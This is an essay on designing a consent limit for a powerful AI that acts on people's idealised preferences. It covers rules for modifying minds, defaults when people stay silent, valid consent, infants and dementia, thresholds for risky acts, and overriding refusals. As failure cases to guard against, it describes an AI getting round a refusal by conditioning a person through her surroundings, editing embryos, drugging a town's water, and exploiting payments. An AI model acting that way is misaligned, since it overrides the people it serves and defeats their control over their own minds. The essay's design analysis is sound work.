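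Sandberg confines his argument to informed, consenting adults. He excludes what he calls pre-persons and deliberate changes to the brain's motivational systems. The designer of an AI that pursues idealized preferences can't make the same exclusions. Under CEV, the AI works from what people would want if they were more the people they wish they were, and changing their motives is the most direct way to turn them into those people.

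### Five ways to improve a town's memory

Suppose an AI wants the people of Ada's town to remember more. It could use any of five methods, all of which would change their brains. It could operate on them or put a memory drug in the water supply. It could redesign homes and phones so that people rehearse what they have learned without noticing. It could give them a good argument for practising. Or it could change the local economy so that jobs requiring a good memory pay much more, and wait ten years.

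A narrow rule requires consent only for direct interventions, which act physically on the body or brain instead of working through what a person perceives and does. A wide rule requires consent for every change the AI can foresee to a person's body or mind. An intermediate rule requires consent for direct interventions and for any large influence that bypasses a person's reasons.

| Change | Narrow rule | Middle rule | Wide rule |
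|---|---|---|---|
| Brain surgery | Consent needed | Consent needed | Consent needed |
| Drug in the water | Consent needed | Consent needed | Consent needed |
| Redesigned surroundings | Allowed | Consent needed if the effect is large and bypasses reasons | Consent needed |
| Argument | Allowed | Allowed | Consent needed |
| Changed economy | Allowed | Mostly allowed | Consent needed |

The narrow rule is the easiest to apply. An inspector can look for a physical intervention, and the AI can always comply by leaving people's bodies alone. The rule doesn't restrict teaching, building or trading. One person in a town of 10,000 can keep the drug out of the water by refusing, but the AI can offer tablets to everyone else, so the loss is small.

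Its serious weakness is that the AI may achieve by other means what a person has refused. If Ada turns down the enhancement and the AI rearranges her home until her memory has changed in much the same way, she could fairly complain that it ignored her. Sandberg makes a similar point about a health official who wants to cure disabled people to save money, including those who see their disability as part of who they are. He thinks a ban on coercive procedures would be better than nothing but not enough, because the official could still press people towards "normal" bodies, for instance by declaring that those who decline are irresponsible and waste public resources.

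The wide rule would cover this kind of pressure, and it fits the idea that Ada cares about keeping her memory as it is, however it might be changed. But almost everything an AI does in public changes somebody's mind. A new bus route affects who meets whom, and under the wide rule anyone affected could block it. The rule also becomes stricter as the AI gets better at prediction. An AI that can foresee which friendships the bus route will lead to must first ask thousands of people, while one that can't may open the route without asking.

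A designer could apply the wide rule only to effects that the AI intends. That would permit the bus route and still cover the redesigned home. But an AI that compares whole outcomes and picks the best may not clearly separate the effects it intends from those it merely accepts, and an inspector would struggle to tell them apart.

The middle rule depends on how an influence works. Douglas and Forsberg point out that telling you a disgusting story that makes you retch doesn't infringe your bodily integrity, but spiking your drink to make you retch does. Similarly, they doubt that a persuasive argument infringes mental integrity, even if it changes someone's mind a great deal. In *Protecting Minds*, Douglas (2026) develops this into a right against mental interference, which protects people from some actions that change their mental states through processes that don't respond to the reasons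 for or against the change. According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'*, the change must also be significant.

Physically modulating someone's brain without consent is the clearest infringement, but Douglas thinks some psychological influences count too. His examples are subliminal imagery and loot boxes, which are prizes of unpredictable value that condition people to keep playing a computer game. In *New Book*, a Uehiro Oxford Institute post about the book, he says more cautiously that the right "likely" protects against these influences.

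Under this test, an argument is permissible because its hearer can find a flaw in it and reject it. Higher pay is a reason to train one's memory, so the changed economy mostly passes too. The redesigned home fails if it would keep changing Ada's memory whatever she thought about it. But every home, including Ada's current one, shapes its occupants' habits to some extent. A designer would need a baseline, such as the surroundings Ada has chosen for herself, and a size below which effects don't count.

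Aas's *In defence of mental integrity* responds to two objections that Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby and Peter Ubel have raised against a right of this kind. They argue that it is superfluous, because more familiar rights already explain the wrongs it covers, and that it demands too much, because people have no general duty not to influence one another's minds. The first objection matters less to an AI designer than to a philosopher, because an AI won't respect the familiar rights either unless someone builds them in. The second is a strong objection to the wide rule but has less force against the middle one, which allows ordinary argument.

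The middle rule looks the most defensible. It stops the AI from getting around Ada's refusal by conditioning her, and it doesn't give every resident a veto over the buses, but it will produce disputes about borderline cases.

### People who have said nothing

The designer also has to decide how the AI should treat silence. Suppose that out of 100 people, 20 have agreed to the enhancement, 10 have refused and 70 have said nothing. If the AI asked those 70, 45 would agree and 25 would refuse.

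Under *act unless refused*, the AI enhances 90 people, including 70 who never agreed, 25 of whom would have refused if asked. Some of the 70 may not know about the offer. The AI also has a reason to act quickly, before more people hear about the procedure and object.

*Act only if permitted.* The AI enhances 20 people and changes nobody without consent. The 45 who would have agreed go without.

*Ask whenever unsure.* If the AI asks all 70 people and they all answer, it enhances the 65 who agree. This is the best result, but it takes 70 conversations, and the designer still has to choose one of the other defaults for those who don't reply.

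It is also risky for the rule to make the AI ask only when it is "unsure", because an AI that is confident a silent person would agree might not ask. Requiring it to ask whenever it lacks permission is safer.

The default can vary with the kind of change. Requiring permission from each person is practical for brain surgery, because the AI can operate on one person and leave the next alone. It is much less practical for redesigning a street, so a designer might settle for public notice and a chance to object, but this gives weaker protection to people who never see the notice.

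### A machine that asks first

Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), combine the permission default with a method for choosing what to ask the user. Their robot might change other things while carrying out a user's task. It represents the world as a list of features, such as whether the carpet is clean and whether a door is open. It may change free features but not locked ones, and it treats unknown features as locked until the user says otherwise. Within these limits, it follows the plan that does best at the task.

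In their example, the user wants the robot to turn off a switch as quickly as is safely possible. The fastest route dirties the carpet. Two slower routes involve moving a box, which might contain something fragile, and opening a door. The slowest route only involves opening the door. Asking about every object in the building would be tedious, so the algorithm first works out which answers could matter:

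1. It plans as if every unknown feature were free, and notes which ones the best plan would change. Here that is only the carpet.
2. It locks the carpet, plans again, and notes that the new best plan changes a box and the door.
3. It repeats this with different combinations locked until no new features appear.

The robot never needs to ask about a feature that none of these plans would change. In the example, this rules out questions about one of the three boxes and one of the doors.

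If the robot may interrupt the user only once, to ask about a limited number of features, it asks the question with the smallest maximum regret. A question's maximum regret is the most that asking a different question could have improved the result in any possible situation.

In an example with invented numbers, the AI is helping Ada keep track of her sources and could change three features: the order of her notes, the lighting in her study (to help her sleep and so remember), and her daily dose of a memory drug. She has asked it to sort the notes, so it may change their order, but it doesn't know whether it may change the lighting or the dose. Sorting the notes is worth 4. Sorting them and changing the lighting is worth 6, sorting them and changing the dose is worth 10, and doing all three is worth 11. The AI may ask about one feature.

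- If it asks about the lighting, the worst case is that she would have refused that but accepted the drug. The AI gets 4 when it could have had 10, a regret of 6.
- If it asks about the drug, the worst case is that she would have refused that but accepted the lighting. The AI gets 4 when it could have had 6, a regret of 2.

The AI therefore asks about the drug. If she agrees, the dose becomes free, and the AI gives her the drug but leaves the lighting alone. If she refuses, the dose becomes locked and the AI only sorts her notes.

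This rule can favour the most intrusive request, even when a yes is very unlikely, because a yes to it is worth the most. If Ada has a 5% chance of accepting the drug and a 90% chance of accepting the lighting, asking about the drug brings an expected gain of 0.05 × 6 = 0.3, while asking about the lighting brings 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Zhang and colleagues tested their method on expected regret, and it did better than a simpler one except when the chance of a yes was close to 0 or 1. But they describe that test with a single probability for all unknown features, so it doesn't show how well the method works when the probabilities differ, as they do for Ada.

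In the main simulations, a robot crossed a six-by-six grid with ten randomly placed carpets. Over 1,500 trials, the method found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, and it scaled much better as the number of features per question grew. A cruder method of choosing questions would make the robot less useful but no less safe, because the robot would still change only features known to be free to change. This is a desirable property for a consent limit, since a mistake about what to ask doesn't itself lead to a violation.

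The same researchers later studied a robot that starts without any acceptable plan. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020), the robot tries to ask as few questions as possible, on average, before it either finds a safe plan or proves that none exists, in which case it stops and tells the user. In one example, the robot has two possible routes. Both require changing the same feature, which has a 50% chance of being free, and each also requires changing a feature of its own, which has a 60% chance of being free. Asking about the shared feature first takes 1.7 questions on average, because a single no ends the search. Starting with one of the likelier features takes 2.24.

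The algorithm would need several changes before it could protect people. It relies on one user to answer for every feature. That is reasonable for the user's own carpet, but the user has no authority to permit changes to Ada's brain, so each feature of a person needs that person's answer. Yudkowsky's proposal has a related problem. When humanity's extrapolated wishes are too chaotic to predict, his young AI leaves the matter pending and suspends itself, shuts down in a controlled way, or calls a programmer, who has no more authority over Ada's brain than the AI does.

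The list of features also has to be complete. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) notes that designers can't in practice identify every harmful side effect in advance, because people use these systems in varied settings. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) considers agents that are unaware of the harm they do, and that either learn from the user's feedback or rely on changes to their surroundings that prevent the harm. Feedback works for a dirty rug, which someone can clean, but it is a poor way to discover that Ada objects to a lasting change in her mind, because the AI will already have made the change.

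Another difficulty is that a single yes permits any change to a feature. Zhang and colleagues consider narrower permissions, such as letting the robot open a door if it closes the door again before finishing, but consent to a brain procedure needs more conditions than that.

### What makes a yes valid

The bioethicists DeGrazia and Millum (2021) write in *Autonomy* that to act autonomously, a person must act intentionally, understand well enough what they are doing, be sufficiently free of controlling influences, and be able to decide in light of their own values.

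They favour judging the ability to decide one decision at a time. Choosing clothes, for example, takes less planning than choosing a pension. At the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health, staff who assess whether someone can consent to a study look at how well that person understands that particular study. Everyone above the threshold for a decision has the same right to make it, even if some reason better than others. The designer should set this threshold by human standards, because an AI might find all human reasoning poor compared with its own.

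Judging capacity this way creates a problem for the changes that Yudkowsky places at long distance, which no present person can understand. Nobody would have the capacity to decide about such a change, so an AI that decides for people who lack capacity could treat the whole population as incapable patients. The designer can prevent this, at least for changes that people don't urgently need, by having a failure to understand the change invalidate a yes but not a no.

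DeGrazia and Millum say that a person who consents must understand the major implications, but not every possible consequence. Someone who lends money, for example, must realise that the borrower now owes it. Ada would need to know roughly what the enhancement does, that it is lasting, what its main risks are and that she could have a searchable diary instead.

Whether consent is free from coercion depends on what the person is already entitled to. For DeGrazia and Millum, a proposal is a threat if carrying it out would leave someone worse off than they should be. A public pharmacist who won't hand over medicine without a bribe is coercing the patient, even though the patient is no worse off than he would otherwise have been. A surgeon who truthfully tells a patient that he will die without an operation isn't coercing him, because she isn't responsible for the danger. If an AI that runs the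 town's housing makes Ada's flat conditional on the enhancement, the designer must know whether she is entitled to the flat before calling that coercion. The designer could settle this in advance by listing what the AI must provide regardless of consent.

The same test helps with the case in which a rival will carry out five procedures on Ada unless the AI carries out one. The AI resembles the surgeon if it tells her the truth about the danger, didn't create it and has no other way to remove it. It resembles the pharmacist if it could stop the rival but holds back so that she will agree.

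DeGrazia and Millum don't object to offers as such. Payment is a problem if it makes people decide badly by their own standards, and the limited evidence on payments to research volunteers doesn't suggest that it does. They worry more about payments that are too low. In their example, researchers who infect volunteers with malaria cut the fee from several thousand pounds to £500 because local people badly need work. An AI that knew everyone's finances could exploit people more precisely by finding the smallest payment each would accept. Persuasion aimed at getting consent can also undermine it, and is harder to detect than a threat.

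### How far consent reaches and how it ends

Suppose Ada changes her mind and agrees to "a memory treatment", thinking of tablets, when the AI means an implant. Her words cover the implant, although she didn't intend to agree to one. If the AI may rely on her words alone, it has a reason to ask vague questions. If it must go by her intention alone, it has to predict what she had in mind, and its predictions again replace her permission. Asking again takes little effort, so the AI can require both, proceeding only if the procedure falls within what she said and she has shown that she understands that she is agreeing to it.

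A specification should therefore tie each act of consent to a procedure, its disclosed effects, a purpose and a period of time. If Ada agrees to an implant that will help with her sources, the AI may not treat that as consent to an update two years later that also steadies her mood.

A person can easily withdraw her consent to an enhancement before the procedure begins. Once it is under way, stopping immediately could injure her, so the AI should stop at the nearest safe point, and she should know beforehand where those points are. After a lasting change, she can no longer withdraw. Reversing the enhancement would be another modification, and the AI would need her consent for that too.

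The enhancement might also change how Ada judges it. If it makes people content with being enhanced, her never asking for a reversal is only weak evidence that she was right to accept. Where the technology allows, the designer could require a temporary version first, which wears off on a fixed date, or sooner if she asks. She would then have her old memory back when she decided whether to accept the permanent version.

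### Infants, dementia and the unborn

None of these conditions can apply to an infant. If the AI may act only with permission, it can't vaccinate her, and under the wide rule it can't even talk to her, since that will alter her mind considerably. If it may act unless she refuses, it can do almost anything to her.

Yudkowsky uses infants to argue against an AI that gives each individual their own extrapolated wish. A six-month-old has no plan to become an adult, and he says that idea comes only from her genes and her parents. An AI that extrapolated purely from the infant's own mind might turn her into what he calls a super-infant instead of letting her grow into an ordinary human. To him this seems like "following philosophy off a cliff". He admits that a much later civilisation might see nothing wrong with it. Or humanity might decide that a mind outside some acceptable range must first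 grow into that range, as a six-year-old might have to reach eighteen before choosing what to become.

The example is hard for the hybrid design because the infant's extrapolated preferences are a poor target and she can't give or refuse consent. Leaving her alone would also shape her mind, and badly, so the designer has to supply some idea of normal development and say who may decide for her. The designer could let parents authorise medical treatment and ordinary upbringing, and postpone optional enhancements until she can choose for herself. Any rule for infants, including this one, builds in a moral judgment of the sort that Yudkowsky wanted to leave to humanity.

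The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes the standard procedure in medical ethics for adults who have lost the ability to decide. Doctors and relatives first follow any instructions the patient left. If there are none, they try to work out what the patient would have chosen. If they know too little for that, they do what is best for the patient, which is also the standard for infants. Instructions left in advance are actual consent or refusal, so a consent limit can accommodate them. Working out what the patient would have chosen relies on hypothetical consent.

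Earlier instructions can conflict with who the patient has become. The encyclopedia describes a woman who values her intellect and leaves instructions not to prolong her life if she develops dementia. Once she has it, she no longer minds, and she enjoys music and gardening. Ronald Dworkin would follow her instructions, because only her earlier self could run her life by her own convictions. Agnieszka Jaworska would not follow them if the woman still values things, such as her family ties, even if she needs help to act on those values. Critics of both views say the decision can affect only the present and the future, so the woman's past interests may not be relevant.

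A consent limit is hardest to apply when a woman with dementia pushes away an implant she agreed to while she was well. A cautious rule would require both her earlier agreement and the absence of present resistance. Under that rule, though, a fear she can no longer explain could keep her from getting a treatment she had wanted. An AI that could cure her dementia might do so and then ask her about the implant. But the cure would itself be a modification, so someone would have to authorise it first, ideally the woman herself while she was still well.

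Nobody can ask people who haven't been born for their consent. Sandberg notes that a child's supposed right to be born with an unmodified genome conflicts with the demand to give children the best possible health. Surgeons already operate on some fetuses to correct congenital defects, and he thinks this changes the future person far more than the genetic methods of his time could.

If the limit protected only living people and today's adults refused a modification, the AI could alter embryos so that the next generation would grow up willing to accept it. It would never have changed anyone who objected. To prevent this, a designer could count a change to an embryo as a modification of the person who will live with it, and let parents authorise such changes only to prevent serious disease. This rule still wouldn't cover an AI that chose which of two embryos to implant, because that choice determines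 who will exist and doesn't change anyone.

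## Acting when a violation is only possible

The discussion so far has assumed that the AI knows whether an act would modify someone without consent. In practice it would often be uncertain. A consent form might belong to another patient with the same name, a new filter might leave traces of a drug in the town's water, or Ada might have agreed to an implant without realising that it was permanent. A rule that forbids violations outright, or puts avoiding them before every other consideration, doesn't settle what the AI should do about an act that has a 1% chance of being a violation.

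### Nozick on risk and compensation

In the fourth chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick admits that risk poses serious problems for a theory of rights. If breaking your arm violates your rights, it is unclear how small a chance of breaking it also violates them. He considers counting an act as a violation when the probability of a harm multiplied by its size reaches some threshold. An obvious threshold is the harm done by the most trivial rights violation, but in the tradition he works in, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so there is no minimum harm to start from.

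A consent limit fits this formula even worse. If the enhancement would only benefit Ada, the expected harm of enhancing her is zero, even when the AI is certain that she has refused. The designer would have to use the probability of a violation instead of the expected harm, and decide how high a probability to allow.

Nozick sees three ways to treat a risky act when nobody can say how much risk is acceptable. Society could prohibit it, permit it if the person responsible compensates anyone whose boundary he actually crosses, or permit it if he compensates everyone he puts at risk. He thinks compensating everyone at risk might be fairest, but working out all the payments would be enormously expensive.

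Compensation suits accidents better than it suits an AI that tries to change people. Nozick considers it for cases where agreement is impossible or very costly to get for reasons other than the victim's refusal, so it wouldn't cover Ada. It would also be hard to tell whether a payment was enough, because the AI would be asking someone whose mind it had just altered. In a footnote, Nozick wonders whether a person who exposes others to risk could give them tranquilizers instead of money, to keep them from feeling afraid. An AI that did this without asking would commit a further violation against everyone it calmed.

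### If any chance counts

Suppose, with invented numbers, that sixty people in Ada's town want the enhancement, and the chance that the clinic will treat someone who hasn't agreed is two in a million. If the AI cancels the programme, the chance of a violation somewhere in its other work is still one in a million. An AI that must minimise the chance of a violation before considering anything else would cancel the programme, even if the enhancement were worth a thousand times as much. Two plans almost never carry exactly the same risk, so the AI's target would almost never affect what it does.

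A side constraint that forbids any chance of a violation is even worse. Cancelling the programme also carries a chance of one, so the AI has no permitted action.

In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010), the philosopher Michael Huemer argues that this difficulty affects every theory on which one consideration outranks any amount of another. If you must never break a promise, and any act might break a promise you have forgotten, then every act is wrong. Theories that give absolute priority to producing something have a similar problem. Huemer imagines a donor who thinks one artistic masterpiece outranks any amount of poverty relief. Paying almost anyone to make art has some chance of producing a masterpiece, so the donor should give nothing to the poor.

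At the other extreme, forbidding an act only when it is certain to violate consent makes the limit useless, because almost nothing is certain. An AI that was 99.9% sure Ada had refused enhancement could still enhance her if the benefit were large enough.

### The two skiers

The natural compromise is to set a cutoff and forbid any act whose chance of violation is above it, whatever the benefits. Below the cutoff, the AI may weigh the risk against the benefits or ignore it. Barrington (2022) notes in *Deontological decision theory* that absolutist theories can give sufficient guidance if agents ignore small enough chances of violating a duty.

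Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, object to cutoffs with a case that Tarsney (2018) retells in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. Two skiers are coming down a mountain on different paths. Each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people, and you can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. You accept a moral theory that requires you to shoot someone who is trying to kill, but absolutely forbids shooting someone who doesn't know what he is doing. You can't tell which description fits either skier.

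Suppose the cutoff is 5%, and each skier has an independent 4% chance of being innocent. You may shoot each one, considered separately. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, so you may not shoot both. This breaks a principle Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If each of two acts is fine whether or not you do the other, it should be fine to do both.

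The chance of at least one violation grows with the number of acts, even when each act is well below the cutoff. If an AI performs a million acts, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of modifying someone without consent, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63%.

Applying the cutoff to the whole series instead would stop most large institutions from operating. Huemer's example is a court system that convicts only when the chance of innocence is less than a thousandth of the cutoff. With a 5% cutoff, the chance must be below 0.005%. A million convictions close to that limit would still include about fifty innocent people. The chance of convicting no innocent people would be practically zero, so the courts would have to close if the 5% applied to all the convictions together.

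Tarsney prefers to judge each choice separately rather than assign a risk to the whole series. He thinks this fits constraints, which apply to each choice as it comes. Suppose you could kill both skiers with one bullet. If you could also shoot them separately, Tarsney treats the single shot as two choices carried out in one movement, so you may still take it. If you can shoot only both or neither, you face one choice with a 7.84% risk, and you may not shoot. He accepts that it is very counterintuitive for the permission to depend on whether you could have used two bullets.

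How an AI divides its work into choices matters more to a designer than how many bullets a marksman has. An AI that adds a drug to a whole town's water supply makes one choice with a high total risk. If it doses each house separately, it makes thousands of low-risk choices, even though everyone drinks the same water.

Tarsney also tries to explain where a cutoff could come from, since it seems arbitrary to permit an act at 27% and forbid it at 28%. He relies on the principle that you should not choose an option if another is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. He ranks doing an absolute duty above any ordinary benefit, and violating one below any ordinary loss. In the simplest cases, the principle then rules out the risky act when the chance of a violation is 50% or more. Tarsney concedes that this is too lax for serious constraints, since a judge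 should not sentence someone who has a 49% chance of being innocent. He offers it as a minimum requirement, and a consent limit would need a much stricter standard.

### Separate limits for separate people

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, defend the cutoff by asking what each potential victim is entitled to object to. If the first skier has a 4% chance of being innocent, shooting the second doesn't change that chance, so the first has no further complaint. The 7.84% is the chance that at least one skier is wronged, and neither skier faces that risk individually. This reasoning fits the case for consent well, because Ada's refusal protects her just as much when the AI is also treating Ben.

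The drawback of a per-person cutoff is that an AI can comply by spreading the risk across many people. Huemer imagines a soldier who can end a war either by shooting one man, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant, or by destroying one of ten cities, chosen at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants. With a cutoff of 10% per person, he may not shoot the man but may destroy a city. With a cutoff of 5%, an AI could pick one of twenty-five towns at random and drug everyone in it. Each person would face only a 4% risk, but the AI would be certain to violate the consent of a whole town.

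Some philosophers respond by counting even the smallest risk as an infringement. McCarthy, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, notes that some risks require the consent of the person exposed and others don't. Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, explains that on McCarthy's view all these risks infringe rights, but strong enough reasons can justify the infringement. Choosing a town at random would then infringe the rights of everyone in all twenty-five towns. But making toast would also infringe your neighbour's rights, because it carries a tiny risk of burning down their house. The right seems weak if wanting toast is enough to justify infringing it.

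Smith thinks the probability of harm may be the wrong thing to measure. Suppose someone picks a revolver at random from a large set, knowing that exactly one has a bullet in one chamber, then aims it at a sleeping man and pulls the trigger. If the set is large enough, the risk is lower than the risk from making toast, but it would still be wrong to do this for fun. Smith distinguishes probability from normalcy, which roughly concerns how far events would have to depart from their normal course for the harm to happen. A toaster fire means something has gone wrong, whereas picking the loaded revolver is just one of the possible results of a random draw.

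Nozick suggested in a footnote that a good theory might separate permissible from impermissible risks by something other than their probability, though he knew of no satisfactory theory that did. One candidate is normalcy, which would forbid the AI to pick a town at random and drug it, since drugging one town is exactly what the plan produces. It would allow a clinic with careful checks that might still mix up two patients. Its implications are less clear for an AI that treats a billion people, because if a mix-up happens every week, it has become a normal part of the programme.

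### A risk budget for each person

Even if the AI counts each person's risk separately, repeated risks to the same person add up. If it takes two independent 4% risks of violating Ada's consent, the chance of at least one violation is 7.84%. One solution is to give each person a budget that limits the total chance that the AI will ever violate that person's consent.

With a lifetime budget of 1%, the AI could take about 10,000 one-in-a-million risks with Ada. At a hundred a day, it would use up the budget in a little over three months. After that it couldn't do anything for her that carried any risk of a violation, however valuable the act. An AI that planned ahead would save the budget for important acts, but it would have to predict what she might need decades later, and it might refuse her harmless services today.

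The designer also has to decide whose acts count against the budget. Huemer raises this problem for juries. If a jury counts only its own earlier convictions, a defendant's fate may depend on which jurors he gets, because those who have already taken a risk must demand stronger evidence. If each jury counts everyone else's convictions, the standard rises with every trial in the country. Copies of an AI need to share one budget, because it would be dangerous if starting a new copy created a new budget. It is harder to say whether competing companies' systems should share one too, and a company might be unable to find out how much its rivals had already used.

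A budget that is small for one person can also allow many violations across a population. If the AI used the full 1% for each of eight billion people, it would violate the consent of about 80 million of them. To keep the expected number below one, each person's risk would have to be below one in eight billion. A designer could add a second budget for the expected total number of violations, which would also stop the AI from drugging a randomly chosen town.

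### Weighing the chance of a violation

Huemer thinks the simplest solution is to give up absolute priority. If a violation that is sure to happen counts against an act with weight *W*, a violation with probability *p* counts with weight *p* × *W*. Risks then add up without paradox, because two 4% risks count for 0.08*W* together and each counts the same whether or not the AI takes the other. According to Tarsney, the philosopher Seth Lazar handles uncertainty in broadly this way for constraints that are not absolute. Tarsney thinks this approach gives up most of what was distinctive about constraints. A defender of Ada's final say could also object that enough benefit to other people would again justify overriding her.

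Others think absolutists can keep their priorities. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that theories with lexical priorities can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations. Lee-Stronach's *Morality, Uncertainty* defends moral constraints against the same criticism and proves results about which types of theory can meet it. Lazar and Lee-Stronach argue that an absolutist can use orthodox expected utility theory, which ranks acts by the average value of their possible results, weighted by probability.

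One way to do this is to cap the total value of ordinary benefits. Suppose that all the benefits the AI could ever provide are worth less than 100, however many people receive them, and a violation counts as a harm of 2,000. No benefit could justify a violation that was certain, or even 5% likely, but the AI could take a 1% chance of one for a benefit worth more than 20. The designer has to choose the cap and the size of the harm, and these determine the cutoff, so no one has to choose it directly.

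The cap also resolves the case of the two skiers. A 4% risk counts as 80 against a shot, so a benefit worth 90 would justify either shot alone. After the first shot, the second can add less than 10 before reaching the cap, which is too little to justify its risk. So whether you may take one shot depends on whether you take the other. But this means the second group of ten people count for less because you have already saved the first. An AI that had helped billions of people would be close to the cap and would have almost no reason to help anyone else.

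### Distant effects and paralysis

An AI could also cause changes that it never sees. In *The Paralysis Argument*, Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill point out that even a drive to the shops has effects that spread indefinitely. It delays other drivers slightly, which changes when some of them conceive children and so which children are born. Over the following centuries, some people will be injured who otherwise wouldn't have been, and others will escape injury. But on most views that include constraints, the reason not to harm people is stronger than the reason to benefit them, so the good effects don't cancel out the bad. Mogensen and MacAskill conclude that anyone who holds such a view should try to do as little as possible. They don't recommend living like this, and suggest that the best response is to accept a demanding duty to benefit people in the distant future.

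Risks to people alive today raise a similar problem. *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem* gives the example of pollution that falls to the ground and carries a small risk of irritating someone's skin. If people had strong protection against even this, nobody could light a fire without the agreement of everyone it might affect. The paper proposes protecting people less strongly against minor infringements than against serious ones.

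The argument is a bigger problem for an AI that acts at large scale than for a driver. If the AI makes ten million decisions a day, each with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of causing someone a bodily change they never agreed to, the chance of at least one such change is about 1% a day and 97% a year. The AI may also foresee effects that a driver couldn't. And it is less able to avoid the problem by doing nothing. If it runs a town's hospitals and power supply, switching itself off would also injure people, and many of them would reasonably regard the injury as something the AI did to them.

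A designer might reply that only intended modifications count. Sergio Tenenbaum defends constraints in a related way. He argues that constraints govern what people do intentionally, and that killing someone is a different action from doing something that might kill, so constraints shouldn't deal with risk by multiplying probabilities by values. On this view, an AI that reroutes traffic isn't modifying the people whose lives turn out differently, so the limit doesn't cover their injuries.

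This removes most of the paralysis, but it permits too much. Smith imagines a man with a broken toaster who is offered toast by a stranger if he will fire a randomly chosen revolver at someone's head. The man only wants the toast and has no wish to put anyone at risk, but it would still be wrong for him to accept. An AI that chose the cheapest water treatment, knowing that it would sedate the town, would be in much the same position.

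Appealing to intention doesn't help either when the doubt is about consent. The AI would intend to enhance Ada, but it doesn't know whether she has agreed. Huemer gives the example of a pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrendering. The pilot could say that he never intended to kill innocent people, since bombing a city full of soldiers would have suited him just as well. If this is no defence, then what matters is whether he had good reason to think they were innocent, and we still need a threshold for how likely their innocence must be. Similarly, the AI still needs to know how sure of Ada's consent it must be before it acts.

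Another reply is to count only direct modifications, as the narrow coverage rule does. The limit then excludes the traffic, the economy and most effects on future generations, but still covers the sedated town, even though the AI didn't intend the sedation. The AI would still have to keep drug residues and pollution low, but engineers already do this for water and air. The limit doesn't protect people whom the AI injures indirectly, though an injury still counts against the act if people's extrapolated preferences oppose it. This reply also leaves the AI free to condition Ada through her surroundings, so the limit should also cover changes that the AI deliberately brings about by bypassing people's reasons.

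### Ninety-nine per cent sure about Ada

Suppose the AI finds a record in which Ada changes her mind and agrees to the enhancement. The AI is 99% sure the record is genuine. The enhancement is worth 10, and the other numbers are the invented ones used above, with an alternative penalty of 12 for a violation.

| Rule | What the AI does | How sure of her consent it must be |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest chance of a violation first | Leaves her alone | Completely |
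| Ban on any chance of a violation | Leaves her alone, if that carries no risk | Completely |
| Ban on certain violations only | Enhances her | Barely at all, if the benefit is large enough |
| Cutoff of 5% | Enhances her | About 95% |
| Lifetime budget of 1% | Enhances her only if it has used none of the budget | 99%, or more if it has used some |
| Penalty of 12 times the chance | Enhances her | More than about 17% |
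| Capped benefits, with a violation costing 2,000 | Leaves her alone | More than 99.5% |

The two strictest rules fail Ada if she really has changed her mind. She could confirm her consent every day for a year, and the AI would still judge it slightly less risky to leave her alone. The penalty of 12 fails her in the opposite way. It protects her when the AI knows she has refused, because 12 is more than 10. But if the AI is only 80% sure that she has refused, the expected penalty is 9.6, and the AI enhances her. To make it wait until it was 99% sure of her consent, the designer would need a penalty of 1,000.

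In most cases the AI should ask Ada again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a doctor, Jill, whose patient has a minor skin complaint. One drug will relieve it without curing it completely. Of two others, one is a perfect cure and the other is fatal, and Jill can't tell which is which. She should prescribe the first, although she knows it isn't the best of the three. Asking Ada isn't the best option either, because if the record is genuine, the question wastes a little time, and if it isn't, the AI could have protected her by leaving her alone. But asking is right while the AI doesn't know whether the record is genuine.

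A small penalty gives the AI little reason to ask. With a penalty of 12, enhancing Ada immediately is worth 10 − 0.12, or 9.88. If her answer would settle whether she consents, asking first is worth 9.9 minus any loss from asking, so the AI asks only if that loss is below 0.02. It would be safer to make asking part of the limit itself. The AI could be absolutely banned from modifying anyone until it has explained the procedure, confirmed the person's identity and received a yes, and required to stop if it has any specific reason to doubt the answer. It can be far more certain that it has taken these steps than that Ada has validly consented. But the steps will sometimes fail, and if one in ten thousand people modified under this rule has not validly consented, an AI that enhances a million people will modify about a hundred without valid consent. The designer has to decide whether that is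 too many.

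## When preventing serious harm may override a refusal

If a consent limit has no exceptions, the AI must accept Ada's refusal whatever the consequences. When she refuses a memory enhancement, she loses only the benefit. The consequences are far worse when she or other people will die without a procedure. The risk to Ada and the risk to others are separate problems, since someone can think she may risk her own life without thinking she may risk her neighbours' lives.

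### If refusing will kill Ada

Suppose a blood vessel in Ada's brain is about to burst. The AI could repair it in an operation that would almost certainly save her, but she refuses.

Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) contains the classic case for respecting a person's refusal. DeGrazia and Millum quote its central principle, that society may use power over an adult against their will only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant".

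Mill allows one exception in the original bridge case, which Enoch adapted. An officer with no time to warn the walker may seize him, because liberty consists in doing what one desires and "he does not desire to fall into the river". But if the bridge is dangerous and not certain to collapse, Mill says only the walker can judge whether the crossing is worth the risk. Other people should warn him and let him go, unless he is a child, delirious or too agitated to think.

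If Ada refuses because she thinks the AI has mixed up her scan with another patient's, and she will collapse before anyone can show her the name on the scan, she is in the same position as the walker, so the AI may operate. If she has seen the scan, understands it and still refuses, she has made a decision about the danger itself, and the AI may only try to persuade her.

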